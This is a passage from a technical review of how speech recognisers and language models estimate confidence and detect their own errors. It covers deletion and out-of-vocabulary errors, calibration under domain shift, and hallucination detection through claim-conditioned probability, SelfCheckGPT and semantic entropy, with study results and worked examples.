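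Missing words, or deletions, can also spoil the selection of training data. Ragni and colleagues found that deletions made up a larger share of the errors in the transcripts with the highest confidence. They had a Swahili telephone recogniser transcribe 500 hours of radio broadcasts, then trained a new recogniser on the quarter with the highest average confidence. On news and topical broadcasts, substitutions fell from 23.4% to 15.6%, but deletions rose from 19.0% to 25.5%, so the total error fell only from 43.7% to 42.0%. The new recogniser had apparently learned to leave words out. When they subtracted a penalty for likely gaps from the confidence scores before selecting the data, deletions fell to 23.7% and the total error to 41.7%.

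Ragni and colleagues' network can't distinguish between one missing word and five. Qiu and colleagues therefore predicted the number of missing words in each gap with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts:

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

Here $k$ is the number of missing words and $\mu$ is the expected number, which a neural network estimates for each gap. If $\mu$ is 0.2, the chance that at least one word is missing is $1-e^{-0.2}$, or 18%. Adding up the expected errors gives an estimate of the word error rate without a correct transcript:

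$$\widehat{\mathrm{WER}} = \frac{\hat D + \hat I + \hat S}{L + \hat D - \hat I}$$

$L$ is the number of words in the hypothesis, and $\hat D$, $\hat I$ and $\hat S$ are the expected numbers of deletions, insertions and substitutions. For a six-word hypothesis with expected counts of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the estimate is 1.0/6.4, or 16%. Without the deletions it would be 8%.

The improvement was small. On voice searches, the typical error of the estimated accuracy (the root mean square) fell from 0.226 to 0.216, and the error-side average precision of the word scores rose from 0.451 to 0.459. Training the model to predict whether the whole utterance was correct helped the word scores more, raising average precision to 0.489. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often the model found the right gap, but they give an example in which the speaker said "Upsal at" and the recogniser wrote "absolut".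 In a model trained on all three tasks, the score for "absolut" fell from 0.62 to 0.24, which would at least give an editor a reason to look there.

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for words missing from the transcript. The detector examines each 80-millisecond frame of audio for which the recogniser wrote nothing and predicts whether the recogniser skipped speech there. To label the skipped words, the researchers distorted recordings of financial calls and marked the words that the recogniser wrote for the clean version but not for the distorted one. Averaged over nine kinds of distortion, the detector found 56% of the deletions and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other frames. It found 92% when part of the recording was missing, which leaves an obvious trace, but only 24% when the distortion was room echo. The labels leave out any word that the recogniser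 also missed in the clean recording.

### Asking the speaker to repeat a few words

A voice assistant that can ask about a short stretch of speech doesn't have to find the exact word it got wrong. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a system that decides during a conversation which words to ask about. They trained it to find errors that a repetition would fix. If a recogniser confuses a word with another that sounds the same, hearing it again more clearly won't help.

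The labels come from two recordings of the same speech, one made with a distant microphone and the other with one close to the speaker. The same recogniser transcribes both, and a token in the distant version counts as wrong where the two texts differ. The location of an error can be ambiguous. If "that that is" becomes "that is", either "that" could be the missing one, so the training labels divide the error between the two possible places. The close microphone also picks up other people nearby, which adds some false errors.

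For each token, a small network estimates the chance $e$ that a repetition would fix an error there, the chance $d$ that such an error is a deletion, and the number $\ell$ of missing words if it is. Its inputs include the recogniser's internal states, its entropy, and whether there was speech in the frames where it wrote nothing. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix is

$$m = e\,[(1-d) + d\,\ell]$$

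With $e = 0.5$, $d = 0.8$ and $\ell = 3$, this is 1.3 errors.

Parashar and colleagues compared their scorer with Tsallis entropy and with Qiu and colleagues' estimator, which they retrained on the same labels and adapted to work during speech. All three scored the same transcripts from two collections of meetings (AMI and NOTSOFAR-1) and two of dinner parties (CHiME-6 and DiPCo). The last three columns give the share of wrong tokens that each method found when 70% of its flags were right.

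| Corpus | Wrong tokens | Entropy | Earlier estimator | New scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 21.5% | 4.0% | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 | 16.4% | 6.3% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| CHiME-6 | 24.8% | 18.5% | 44.4% | 49.4% |
| DiPCo | 19.3% | 11.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |

Entropy found few errors at this precision. The new scorer did much better on the first three corpora, but it still missed more than half the errors on all four, even though errors were common. On DiPCo, which has only 0.7 hours of training speech, it did slightly worse than entropy. It had the highest average precision on every corpus, but it beat the earlier estimator by only 1.0 to 3.3 points. Most of its advantage was at the top of the ranking, which is the part that matters when a system can ask only a few questions.

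The system asks the speaker to repeat a stretch of words when the total expected gain exceeds the penalties for repeating and interrupting. Suppose three neighbouring words have expected gains of 0.9, 1.3 and 0.7, and the penalties are 0.5 for each repeated word and 1 for the interruption. Subtracting the repetition penalties leaves 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2, or 1.4, which is more than the interruption penalty, so the system asks. The detector doesn't need to identify which of the three words is wrong. If all three were right, the speaker has wasted a few seconds, and the transcript usually stays the same.

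In one example from AMI, the recogniser wrote "We have the number buttons", and the system asked what came before "the number". The reply was "Leave out", which was correct. A language model inserts the reply into the transcript and can change only the words the system asked about.

Parashar and colleagues measured the burden on speakers as the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each word repeated in that minute. Five interruptions and 20 repeated words a minute, for example, make a burden of 6. At that burden, the system removed 23% of the word errors on AMI when a synthetic voice gave the replies, which would lower a word error rate of 30% to about 23%. It removed 16% when the replies came from the close microphone. On CHiME-6, at a burden of 7, it removed 18% with the synthetic voice and 13% with the close microphone. A language model that corrected the transcript from the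 recogniser's five best hypotheses, without asking anyone, removed 6% of the errors on AMI and 5% on CHiME-6.

Five interruptions a minute would be too many for most conversations. The speakers were also simulated, and real people may rephrase what they said or lose patience. Peng and colleagues also used simulated users to test a system that asks up to three rounds of questions after each utterance. It reduced the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy financial calls and from 6.1% to 4.7% on Indian-accented English, or to 5.2% when the simulated replies had the speaker's own accent. On clean news sentences, asking questions was not significantly better than a single correction by a language model.

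Parashar and colleagues also tested whether their scorer works on a corpus it wasn't trained on. A scorer trained on AMI reached an average precision of 63.2% on NOTSOFAR-1, compared with 59.8% for one trained on NOTSOFAR-1. A scorer trained on CHiME-6 reached 54.8% on DiPCo, compared with 44.1% for one trained on DiPCo. Recall at 70% precision was also higher for the CHiME-6 scorer, at 24.4% compared with 10.0%.

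These gains came from having more data. AMI has 62.9 hours of training speech and NOTSOFAR-1 has 6.2, while CHiME-6 has 28.5 and DiPCo has 0.7. When Parashar and colleagues cut AMI to the size of NOTSOFAR-1 and CHiME-6 to the size of DiPCo, average precision fell to 55.8% on NOTSOFAR-1 and 41.8% on DiPCo, lower than that of the scorers trained on those corpora. Recall at 70% precision fell to 28.3% on NOTSOFAR-1 and 3.3% on DiPCo. The reduced CHiME-6 set came from a single dinner party, so another party might have given a rather different result. Each test also used the same kind of event for training and testing, either meetings or dinner parties.

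## What happened on speech unlike the training data?

A recogniser trained on audiobooks makes many more errors on telephone calls, which differ in vocabulary, speaking style and sound quality. Its confidence scores often don't fall enough to reflect the extra errors, and sometimes they also get worse at separating right words from wrong ones.

These two problems need different fixes. If the scores are too high but the ranking is intact, an editor who starts with the lowest scores will still find the misrecognized words, and a mapping fitted on transcribed speech of the new kind can correct the scores. If the ranking has got worse, such a mapping doesn't help.

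### Why the scores fail

An estimator scores a word from a set of clues $x$, such as its token probabilities and its length. Bayes' rule splits the odds that the word is correct into two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{wrong}\,|\,x)} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{p(x\,|\,\text{correct})}{p(x\,|\,\text{wrong})}$$

The factor $P(\text{correct})/P(\text{wrong})$ depends only on the recogniser's overall accuracy. Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of words right on audiobooks (odds of 19 to 1) and 60% right on telephone calls (1.5 to 1). If nothing else changes, the odds for every word fall by a factor of 12.7, but an estimator trained on audiobooks still uses the old odds. A word it scores 0.99 has a 0.89 chance of being right, a word it scores 0.95 has a 0.60 chance, and a word it scores 0.90 has a 0.42 chance. The estimator loses its calibration, but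 the words stay in the same order, so the ROC area doesn't change.

The other factor describes what the recogniser's errors usually look like, and it can change too. On audiobooks, the recogniser gets long words wrong more often than short ones. If people on the telephone pronounce words like "and" and "of" less clearly, short words may become the more likely errors, and the estimator will rank them too high. An unfamiliar accent may also lower the token probabilities of words that the recogniser gets right, which would make a low probability a much weaker sign of an error.

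Recognisers with a fixed vocabulary also can't write words outside it. They instead write known words that sound similar, and these can get high confidence scores if they fit the sentence.

### From audiobooks to Common Voice

Jia and Van hamme trained a recogniser on 360 hours of audiobooks and tested it on Common Voice recordings by speakers with US accents. The word error rate rose from 4.6% on clean audiobooks to 45.8% on Common Voice. They compared softmax with four estimators, all trained on audiobooks. Three follow designs that Qiu and colleagues tested, and the fourth is a small one that Jia and Van hamme designed. They then retrained the estimators on 20,000 transcribed Common Voice utterances, probably a little over 20 hours of speech. The table gives the results for words.

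| Score | ROC area: audiobooks | Common Voice | After retraining | NCE: audiobooks | Common Voice | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.931 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.336 | −0.485 | −0.485 |
| Token labels, simple layers | 0.899 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.337 | −0.278 | 0.073 |
| Token labels, transformer | 0.886 | 0.783 | 0.776 | 0.314 | −0.225 | 0.062 |
| Word labels, transformer | 0.912 | 0.772 | 0.862 | 0.325 | −0.327 | 0.302 |
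| Small estimator | 0.899 | 0.778 | 0.891 | 0.356 | −0.198 | 0.412 |

Before retraining, all five scores had a negative normalised cross-entropy on Common Voice, so using the average accuracy as the confidence for every word would have scored better. Calibrated scores would have had a normalised cross-entropy of at least 0, however poorly they ranked the words. The expected calibration error of the softmax score rose from 1.7% to 23.8%.

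The ranking also got worse. For softmax, the share of pairs in which a wrong word scored higher than a correct one rose from 7% to 21%.

Part of the collapse seems to come from combining token scores into word scores. For single tokens on Common Voice, softmax had a normalised cross-entropy of only −0.029, and the estimators stayed positive, at 0.125 to 0.248. Jia and Van hamme average the token scores, although a word is correct only if all its tokens are. If a word has two tokens with independent errors and each has a 98% chance of being right, the word has a 96% chance, so the mean is 2 points too high. If each token has an 80% chance, the word has a 64% chance, and the mean is 16 points too high. Errors within a word tend to occur together, which makes the real gap smaller, but averaging still overstates word confidence more on difficult speech.

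This may also explain why retraining helped some estimators much more than others. The two estimators with token labels appear to get their word scores by averaging. After retraining, their expected calibration error was 2.3% and 4.0% for tokens but still 11.7% and 13.2% for words, and their ranking of words barely changed. The two that score words directly improved in both ranking and calibration.

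The small estimator's ROC area recovered almost to its level on audiobooks. The estimator uses only five numbers per word, all taken from the recogniser's search, so those numbers already contained the evidence needed to rank the words. The estimator had lacked examples of what they look like when a word in this kind of speech is wrong.

The paper describes the retraining inconsistently. According to the text, the recogniser stayed the same, but according to a table caption, it had been trained on Common Voice. The softmax results are practically identical before and after the retraining, which supports the text, since a different recogniser would have produced different words and scores.

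### Does ranking survive when calibration fails?

On unfamiliar speech, confidence scores may become worse at ranking words by how likely they are to be correct, and much less well calibrated. The clearest support comes from *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025), which mixed 400 recorded sentences with noise at 29 levels and transcribed them with a medium-sized Whisper model. At 0 decibels (dB), the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and at −18 dB, the noise is 63 times as powerful as the speech. "Confident errors" means the share of all tokens that are wrong and have a softmax probability of at least 0.7.

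| Speech relative to noise | NCE | Expected calibration error | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.133 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.224 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.173 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| −15 to −10 dB | −0.024 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| −18 to −15 dB | −0.893 | 24.0% | 22.4% |

Huo and colleagues measured ranking by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of correct tokens flagged equals the share of wrong tokens missed. Guessing gives 50%. The rate was around 25% in light noise and 28.8% over the whole range from −18 to −5 dB. Ranking was already mediocre in light noise and got slightly worse, while calibration broke down.

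The word error rate began to climb steeply at about 0 dB, but calibration held until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB, so up to that point the softmax scores fell roughly in line with accuracy. Huo and colleagues also removed obvious hallucinations, in which the model writes text unrelated to the audio, which probably makes the results in heavy noise look better than they would in use.

In Oneață and colleagues' study, the audiobook recogniser's confidence scores separated correct words from errors almost as well on TED talks as on audiobooks, but much less well on Common Voice. The scores, which were summed log probabilities, had a ROC area of 0.82 on both sets of audiobooks, 0.80 on TED talks and 0.65 on Common Voice. Errors were five times as common on the talks as on the clean audiobooks. The comparison of ROC areas is only approximate, because the errors differ between test sets.

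Li and colleagues tested an audiobook recogniser on TED talks and Switchboard telephone calls. They had pretrained its encoder on 57,700 hours of untranscribed audiobooks and then trained the recogniser on 100 transcribed hours. They also trained two confidence estimators only on audiobooks, one to score words and the other to score whole utterances. The last four columns give equal error rates.

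| Test set | Word error rate | Words: softmax | Words: estimator | Utterances: softmax | Utterances: estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 2.7% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 21.5% |
| Harder audiobooks | 4.9% | 19.9% | 15.4% | 38.6% | 18.4% |
| Talks | 9.4% | 24.1% | 18.3% | 47.7% | 23.2% |
| Telephone calls | 28.3% | 20.2% | 18.6% | 36.6% | 28.4% |

In these figures, the estimators' advantage over softmax is as large on the talks as on the audiobooks and shrinks only on the calls, although Li and colleagues conclude that it shrinks as the speech becomes less like the training data. On the calls, the estimators reduced the equal error rate by 8% for words and 23% for utterances, compared with 24% and 49% on clean audiobooks. Softmax ranked words slightly better on the calls than on clean audiobooks, even though ten times as many words were wrong.

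Better ranking didn't always bring a better normalised cross-entropy. On the talks, the word estimator scored 0.122, worse than softmax at 0.168, even after Li and colleagues had corrected both with a piecewise linear mapping. Yet the estimator had the better expected calibration error, at 3.4% compared with 6.2%. A few very confident errors could explain the conflict. In the earlier example with 10% of words wrong, the baseline penalty was 0.469 bits per word. If one word in a hundred is wrong with a score of 0.999, those words add 0.10 bits per word to the penalty, which lowers the normalised cross-entropy by 0.21. They hardly affect the calibration error, which averages over all the words. On the calls, the estimator did better on both measures.

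The summary is therefore right about calibration in severe conditions but too simple about ranking. In these studies, ranking ranged from unharmed on telephone calls to badly damaged on Common Voice, and the word error rate did not predict the damage. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that calibration and ranking also did not change together in language models under domain shift.

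### Repairs without transcripts of the new speech

Transcribing thousands of utterances is expensive, so Li and colleagues looked for a fix that needed only untranscribed recordings and unrelated text from the new domain. Their recogniser first transcribed each recording. As Li, Qiu and colleagues had done, they then trained the estimators on masked audio and eight hypotheses per recording, but they marked as wrong anything that differed from the automatic transcript. They mixed this material with audiobooks in a ratio of 1 to 9. They also trained a language model on the new domain's text and gave the estimators its probabilities as extra inputs.

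The labels are imperfect because they treat the recogniser's transcript of the full recording as correct. Suppose a speaker says "sang" and the recogniser outputs "sank" for the full recording. If it outputs "thank" for the masked recording, "thank" is correctly labelled as an error. If it outputs "sank" again, "sank" is labelled as correct. The estimator can therefore learn to detect words that change when the audio gets worse, but not errors that the recogniser makes every time. Li and colleagues warn that on speech very different from the training data, the automatic transcripts may be too poor to serve as labels.

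The method still worked on both domains. The equal error rate for words fell from 18.3% to 16.1% on the talks and from 18.6% to 14.8% on the calls. On the talks, where Li and colleagues tested the parts separately, the automatic transcripts alone lowered it to 16.4%, while the language model alone raised it slightly, to 18.6%. The normalised cross-entropy rose from 0.122 to 0.347 on the talks and from 0.338 to 0.469 on the calls. These calibration figures were calculated after the piecewise linear mapping, which was fitted on a development set with human transcripts. The improvement in ranking did not require any such transcripts.

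The gain matters for choosing training data. Of the 200 telephone utterances with the highest softmax confidence, 57.5% contained at least one error. The figure fell to 23.0% when the audiobook estimator ranked the utterances, and to 17.0% with the repaired estimator. The repair also helped after Li and colleagues had pretrained the recogniser on recordings from the new domains, even though this pretraining had already lowered its word error rate.

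Huo and colleagues added artificial noise to transcribed audiobooks instead of using target recordings, so they had the correct text for every noisy recording. A small network learned to flag tokens likely to be confident errors and to lower their scores by choosing a temperature above 1 for each. Between −18 and −5 dB, this reduced the expected calibration error from 8.6% to 3.6% and raised the normalised cross-entropy from 0.064 to 0.192. The equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

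Only about 30% of the flagged tokens were confident errors, so the method also lowered the scores of many correct tokens. Between −5 and 0 dB, where the scores had been well calibrated, the calibration error rose from 3.8% to 7.6%. The test noise was the same artificial kind as the training noise, so the result might not hold for real noise, such as that of a busy street.

| Repair | Recordings of the new speech | Transcripts of the new speech | Ranking | Calibration |
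|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on 20,000 utterances | Yes | Yes | Large gain for two estimators, almost none for two | Gain for all four |
| Automatic transcripts and new text | Yes | Only for the final mapping | Moderate gain | Gain |
| Lower scores for suspect tokens | No, artificial noise instead | No | Almost no gain | Gain in heavy noise, loss in moderate noise |

Broad pretraining also needs no target data, and in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests it gave good rankings on many kinds of unfamiliar speech.

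### Words outside the vocabulary

In a classical recogniser, a word outside the vocabulary has a prior probability of zero, so the search can only match its sound to other words. *Out-of-vocabulary word detection and beyond* (Kombrink, Hannemann and Burget, 2010) gives the example of a speaker who said "sort of a blueish medium". The vocabulary lacked "blueish", and the recogniser wrote "sort of evolution you". The unknown word also caused an error in the next word, "medium", which was in the vocabulary.

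Lattice posteriors detect these errors poorly because the correct word is on none of the lattice's paths. In *Confidence Estimation, OOV Detection and Language ID Using Phone-to-Word Transduction*, White, Zweig and colleagues (2008) tested the posteriors on newspaper sentences read aloud, using a 5,000-word vocabulary that lacked 5% of the words spoken. At a 2% false alarm rate, the posteriors found 25% of all errors but only 15% of those caused by words missing from the vocabulary.

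White and colleagues therefore added a second recogniser, which writes down speech sounds without using a dictionary. It makes many mistakes, but its output isn't limited to known words. They converted its sounds into words, allowing for misheard sounds, and compared the result with the main recogniser's text. When the speaker uses known words, the two texts tend to match. In one sentence, the main recogniser wrote "new morris" for "numerous" and "are part" for "art", and the texts differed in exactly those places. Adding this comparison and a similar one between the two recognisers' strings of sounds raised detection to 40% of all errors and 30% of those caused by unknown words, at the same rate of false alarms.

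*Posterior-based Out of Vocabulary Word Detection in Telephone Speech* (Kombrink, Burget and colleagues, 2009) applied the same idea to telephone calls. For every 10 milliseconds of speech, each recogniser gave a probability for every speech sound. The vocabulary-bound recogniser's probabilities were calculated from its lattice with the forward-backward algorithm. A neural network compared the two sets of probabilities and estimated the chances of silence, a correctly recognised word, a misrecognised known word and an unknown word. Averaging these estimates over a word's duration gave the word's score. The table gives equal error rates.

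| Tested on | Trained on | Unknown words | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read news | Read news | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Read news | Telephone calls | 14.4% | 17.6% |
| Telephone calls | Telephone calls | 21.7% | 23.5% |
| Telephone calls | Read news | 25.8% | 25.8% |

Training the network on the other kind of speech worsened its detection of unknown words by 3 to 4 points and its detection of errors in general by less. The network's scores degraded less than the entropy of the competing words, which was the best confidence score the group had derived from a lattice. The entropy's equal error rate for unknown words was 18.6% on read news and 35.1% on telephone calls, another case in which ranking became much worse.

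Telling unknown words apart from ordinary errors was harder. When the network had to assign each word on the calls to one of the four classes, it found only 21% of the unknown words, and 61% of its "unknown" labels were correct. The researchers had created most of the unknown words by cutting the vocabulary to 2,860 words. As with errors in general, precision would be lower if unknown words were rarer.

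Lecouteux, Linarès and Favre's *Combined low level and high level features for Out-Of-Vocabulary Word detection* shows the effect in French radio news, with a vocabulary of 67,000 words. Only 982 of the 70,011 spoken words were unknown. The detector found 43% of them with a false detection rate of 2.5%, or 90% with a rate of 17.5%. If these rates refer to all the other words, only about one flag in five was correct at the stricter setting and one in 15 at the looser one. The features of the neighbouring words were more informative than the word's own, which is consistent with the damage to "medium". This helps detection but makes it harder to tell exactly which word was unknown.

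Another approach lets the recogniser mark a word as unknown. Hazen and Bazzi (2001), in *A Comparison and Combination of Methods for OOV Word Detection*, added a generic word to the vocabulary of a telephone weather service. It could match any sequence of sounds, and they adjusted a penalty on it to control how often the recogniser chose it. The generic word detected unknown words better than a trained confidence score, but the confidence score was better at finding errors in general.

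For place names, the two methods did about equally well, because the recogniser often replaced an unknown place with a known one. The caller would then get the forecast for the wrong town. With thresholds that accepted 98% of the correctly recognised place names, either method alone also accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Using both reduced this to 40%.

Kombrink, Hannemann and Burget preferred a similar hybrid for locating the unknown word. Comparing two recognisers can cast doubt on "evolution", but that word doesn't start and end where "blueish" does. A recogniser that can switch to short sound units could ideally write "sort of a bl-uw-ih-sh medium", which marks where the unknown word starts and ends, leaves the surrounding words intact, and gives a rough pronunciation from which to guess the spelling. Flagging only the stretches written in sound units gave high precision but missed many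 unknown words. Adding the scores from the two-recogniser comparison found more of them but also produced more false alarms.

Most end-to-end recognisers build words from smaller tokens, so they can in principle spell a word that never appeared in their training data. For example, a token model can write "blueish" as "blue" and "ish". But a spelling that was rare or absent in training still tends to get a low probability, and the recogniser may output a familiar word that sounds similar instead. Misrecognising a new word is no longer inevitable, but the recogniser has no generic word or switch to sound units to show that the word is new.

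## Do token probabilities and resampled answers mark a language model's errors?

Token probability and agreement among resampled answers can both be used without a trained detector. A low probability in speech recognition usually means that another word may be the right one, but in text it may only mean that the model could have phrased the same thing differently.

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. There are several correct answers, because George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the rest of each answer is nearly certain once the first token is chosen.

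| Answer | Probability of the first token | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| George Eliot. | 0.40 | yes |
| It was George Eliot. | 0.32 | yes |
| Mary Ann Evans. | 0.24 | yes |
| Charles Dickens. | 0.04 | no |

The model has a 96% chance of answering correctly, but no first token has a probability above 0.40. An editor that flags everything below 0.70 would flag the first word of every right answer. The entropy of the first token is 1.73 bits, but it falls to 0.24 bits if we combine the three right answers into one option with a probability of 0.96, which leaves 0.04 for a wrong answer.

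The opposite problem appears one token later. After "Charles", the token "Dickens" has a probability close to 1, because the model has already made the mistake and is now completing a familiar name. "Eliot" after "George" is just as probable. *TDGNet* (2026) uses token entropy as a baseline for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. It likewise notes that entropy catches simple errors but often fails when the model is confidently wrong.

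### Adding up the alternatives that keep the claim

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three reasons why a model spreads its probability over several words. The probability may be split between different things to mention next, such as a person's field of study or the year they graduated. It may be split between different wordings, such as "art" or "painting". Or it may be split between conflicting claims about the same fact, and only this kind of split suggests that the text is false.

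Their score, claim-conditioned probability, tries to remove the first two. It starts with the ten most probable alternatives at a word's position and puts each one in place of the word. A small natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, compares each new version with the original. The score is

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x) = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{implies}} p_k}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{implies or contradicts}} p_k}$$

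where $p_k$ is the probability of alternative $k$, and the written word counts as implying itself.

In an invented example, a model writes "she worked as a physician". It gives "physician" a probability of 0.30, "doctor" 0.24, "nurse" 0.06, "volunteer" 0.22 and "young" 0.18. "Doctor" makes the same claim and "nurse" contradicts it. "Volunteer" and "young" do neither, since a volunteer or a young woman can also be a physician, so they don't count toward the score. The score is the combined probability of "physician" and "doctor" (0.54) divided by that of "physician", "doctor" and "nurse" (0.60). This gives 0.90, three times the token probability of "physician".

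The numerator works like the sum over copies of "ship" in a lattice, where the copies differed only in their timing. The denominator of claim-conditioned probability leaves out every alternative that changes the subject, whereas a lattice posterior divides by the total for all paths. The method also looks only one word ahead, while the backward sums in a lattice include everything that follows an edge. In the *Middlemarch* example, an NLI model would probably drop "It" as neutral but treat "Mary" as contradicting "George", so the score for "George" would be 0.40/0.68, or 0.59. If the comparison could include the whole name, the score would be 0.64/0.68, or 0.94.

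Fadeeva and colleagues score a claim by multiplying the scores of its words, counting function words such as "the" as 1. They tested the method on short biographies of famous people, which they split into single claims with GPT-4. FactScore, an automatic checker with access to Wikipedia, labelled the English claims. The table compares the method with the product of the token probabilities and with the highest token entropy in the claim. The last three columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for unsupported claims.

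| Model | ROC area: claim-conditioned | Probability | Entropy | Error-side area: claim-conditioned | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Removing the irrelevant doubt improved the scores for every model, but they are still weak. By comparison, seven of the nine speech recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested had ROC areas of 0.78 or more for single words.

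Part of the gap may come from the labels, because FactScore agreed with human annotators on only 77% of a sample of Vicuna's claims. With human labels, claim-conditioned probability reached a ROC area of 0.78 on Vicuna, compared with 0.67 for token probability and 0.72 for FactScore. That sample had only 100 claims, so the lead over FactScore could be due to chance. On human-labelled claims in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, the ROC areas ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. The lowest was for GPT-4 in Arabic. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute this to its small number of false claims, but having few false claims makes a ROC area noisier without systematically lowering it.

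The method adds little computing time. It raised the time for 100 biographies from 18.5 seconds to 20.1, or to 19.1 with a smaller NLI model. These times exclude splitting the text into claims.

How the text is split also determines how precisely the method can locate an error. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls a single token too small to carry a meaning and a whole output often too large to judge as correct or incorrect, which leaves claims as the natural unit. *HalluEntity* (2025) uses a smaller unit, combining token scores, including entropy and claim-conditioned probability, over each name or other entity in a text.

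### Predicting errors from the question

A language model also gives a probability to each token it reads. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used these probabilities to predict a mistake before the model answers. In its tasks, the model had to decide whether an idiom, a metaphor or a similar expression was used literally or figuratively in a given sentence.

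For each token of the sentence, they computed its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, and the entropy at that position. They also measured how much the token helps to predict the next one, and computed a version of surprisal with a penalty for spread-out distributions. A small classifier then used the averages and maxima of these measures to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Unlike the other methods discussed here, this one needs labelled answers for training. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for wrong answers on idioms, with a small neural network as the classifier.

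| Model | Log probability only | Whole-sentence features | With features of the idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 27.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

The highest scores mean little, because a classifier that flags every answer has an F1 of 86 if the model gets 75% of its answers wrong. On one of the other tasks, all three baselines and the whole-sentence features had the same F1 of 98.9 for the smallest Llama model, which suggests that the classifiers flagged everything.

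In Mi and colleagues' figures, the clear gains are on the larger models, where log probability alone found no errors at all. Models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters gain almost nothing or lose, although Mi and colleagues write that the gains are especially visible on them. Measuring the idiom separately helped the larger models further, so the position of a difficulty in the question does help predict that the answer will be wrong. But it can't show which part of a longer answer to correct.

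### Asking again

A language model can produce alternatives if it is sampled again, although it keeps no lattice. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then sampled 20 more passages for each prompt. They asked ChatGPT whether each sample supported each sentence in the original passage. A sentence's score is the share of samples that do not support it, so a sentence that 14 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.70. A version that needs less compute uses the average contradiction probability from a natural language inference (NLI) model.

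Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The first column of results shows how well each method detects all the sentences with errors. The second shows results on a harder test, which counts only entirely invented sentences and excludes passages that are invented throughout. Both columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors, out of 100.

| Score | Any error | Entirely invented |
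|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Average log probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Lowest log probability | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| Highest entropy | 85.8 | 32.4 |
| Agreement, NLI model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Agreement, ChatGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Wikipedia instead of samples, ChatGPT | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The scores in the first column are high largely because errors were so common. In the second column, agreement still did clearly better than GPT-3's own probabilities. The last row replaces the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the first score but raised the second from 53.2 to 65.3, so the samples must have supported some invented sentences.

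Manakul and colleagues also tried judging GPT-3's text by the token probabilities of another model, LLaMA. The average log probability scored 75.4 for detecting any error, barely above random. They suggest that models differ in style, so a model can assign a common word a low probability because it would have written the sentence differently.

The method requires 20 extra passages and, at about eight sentences per passage, about 160 questions to ChatGPT. With only four samples, it ranked whole passages almost as well, and its correlation with human judgements fell from 0.78 to 0.76. The method can identify which sentence contains an error, but not which part of the sentence is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) instead compares single facts across samples, and reports that this helps a model correct its text significantly more than sentence-level scores do.

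### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each question, grouping those that imply each other in both directions. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum over its answers $s$:

$$P(c|x) = \sum_{s\in c} P(s|x), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c|x)\log P(c|x)$$

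Grouping the answers reduced the entropy from 1.73 to 0.24 bits in the *Middlemarch* example. In practice, each answer's probability is calculated from its average log probability per token, so that long answers don't look improbable just because of their length. The group probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average ROC area of 0.790. Ordinary entropy over the sampled texts averaged 0.691, so grouping the texts by meaning made a large difference. Asking the model to judge its own answer gave an average of 0.698.

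Grouping also introduces errors. When one model dated the launch of a television service, some of its sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in different groups and the model looked uncertain. A one-way test like the one in claim-conditioned probability would count the full date as support for the year.

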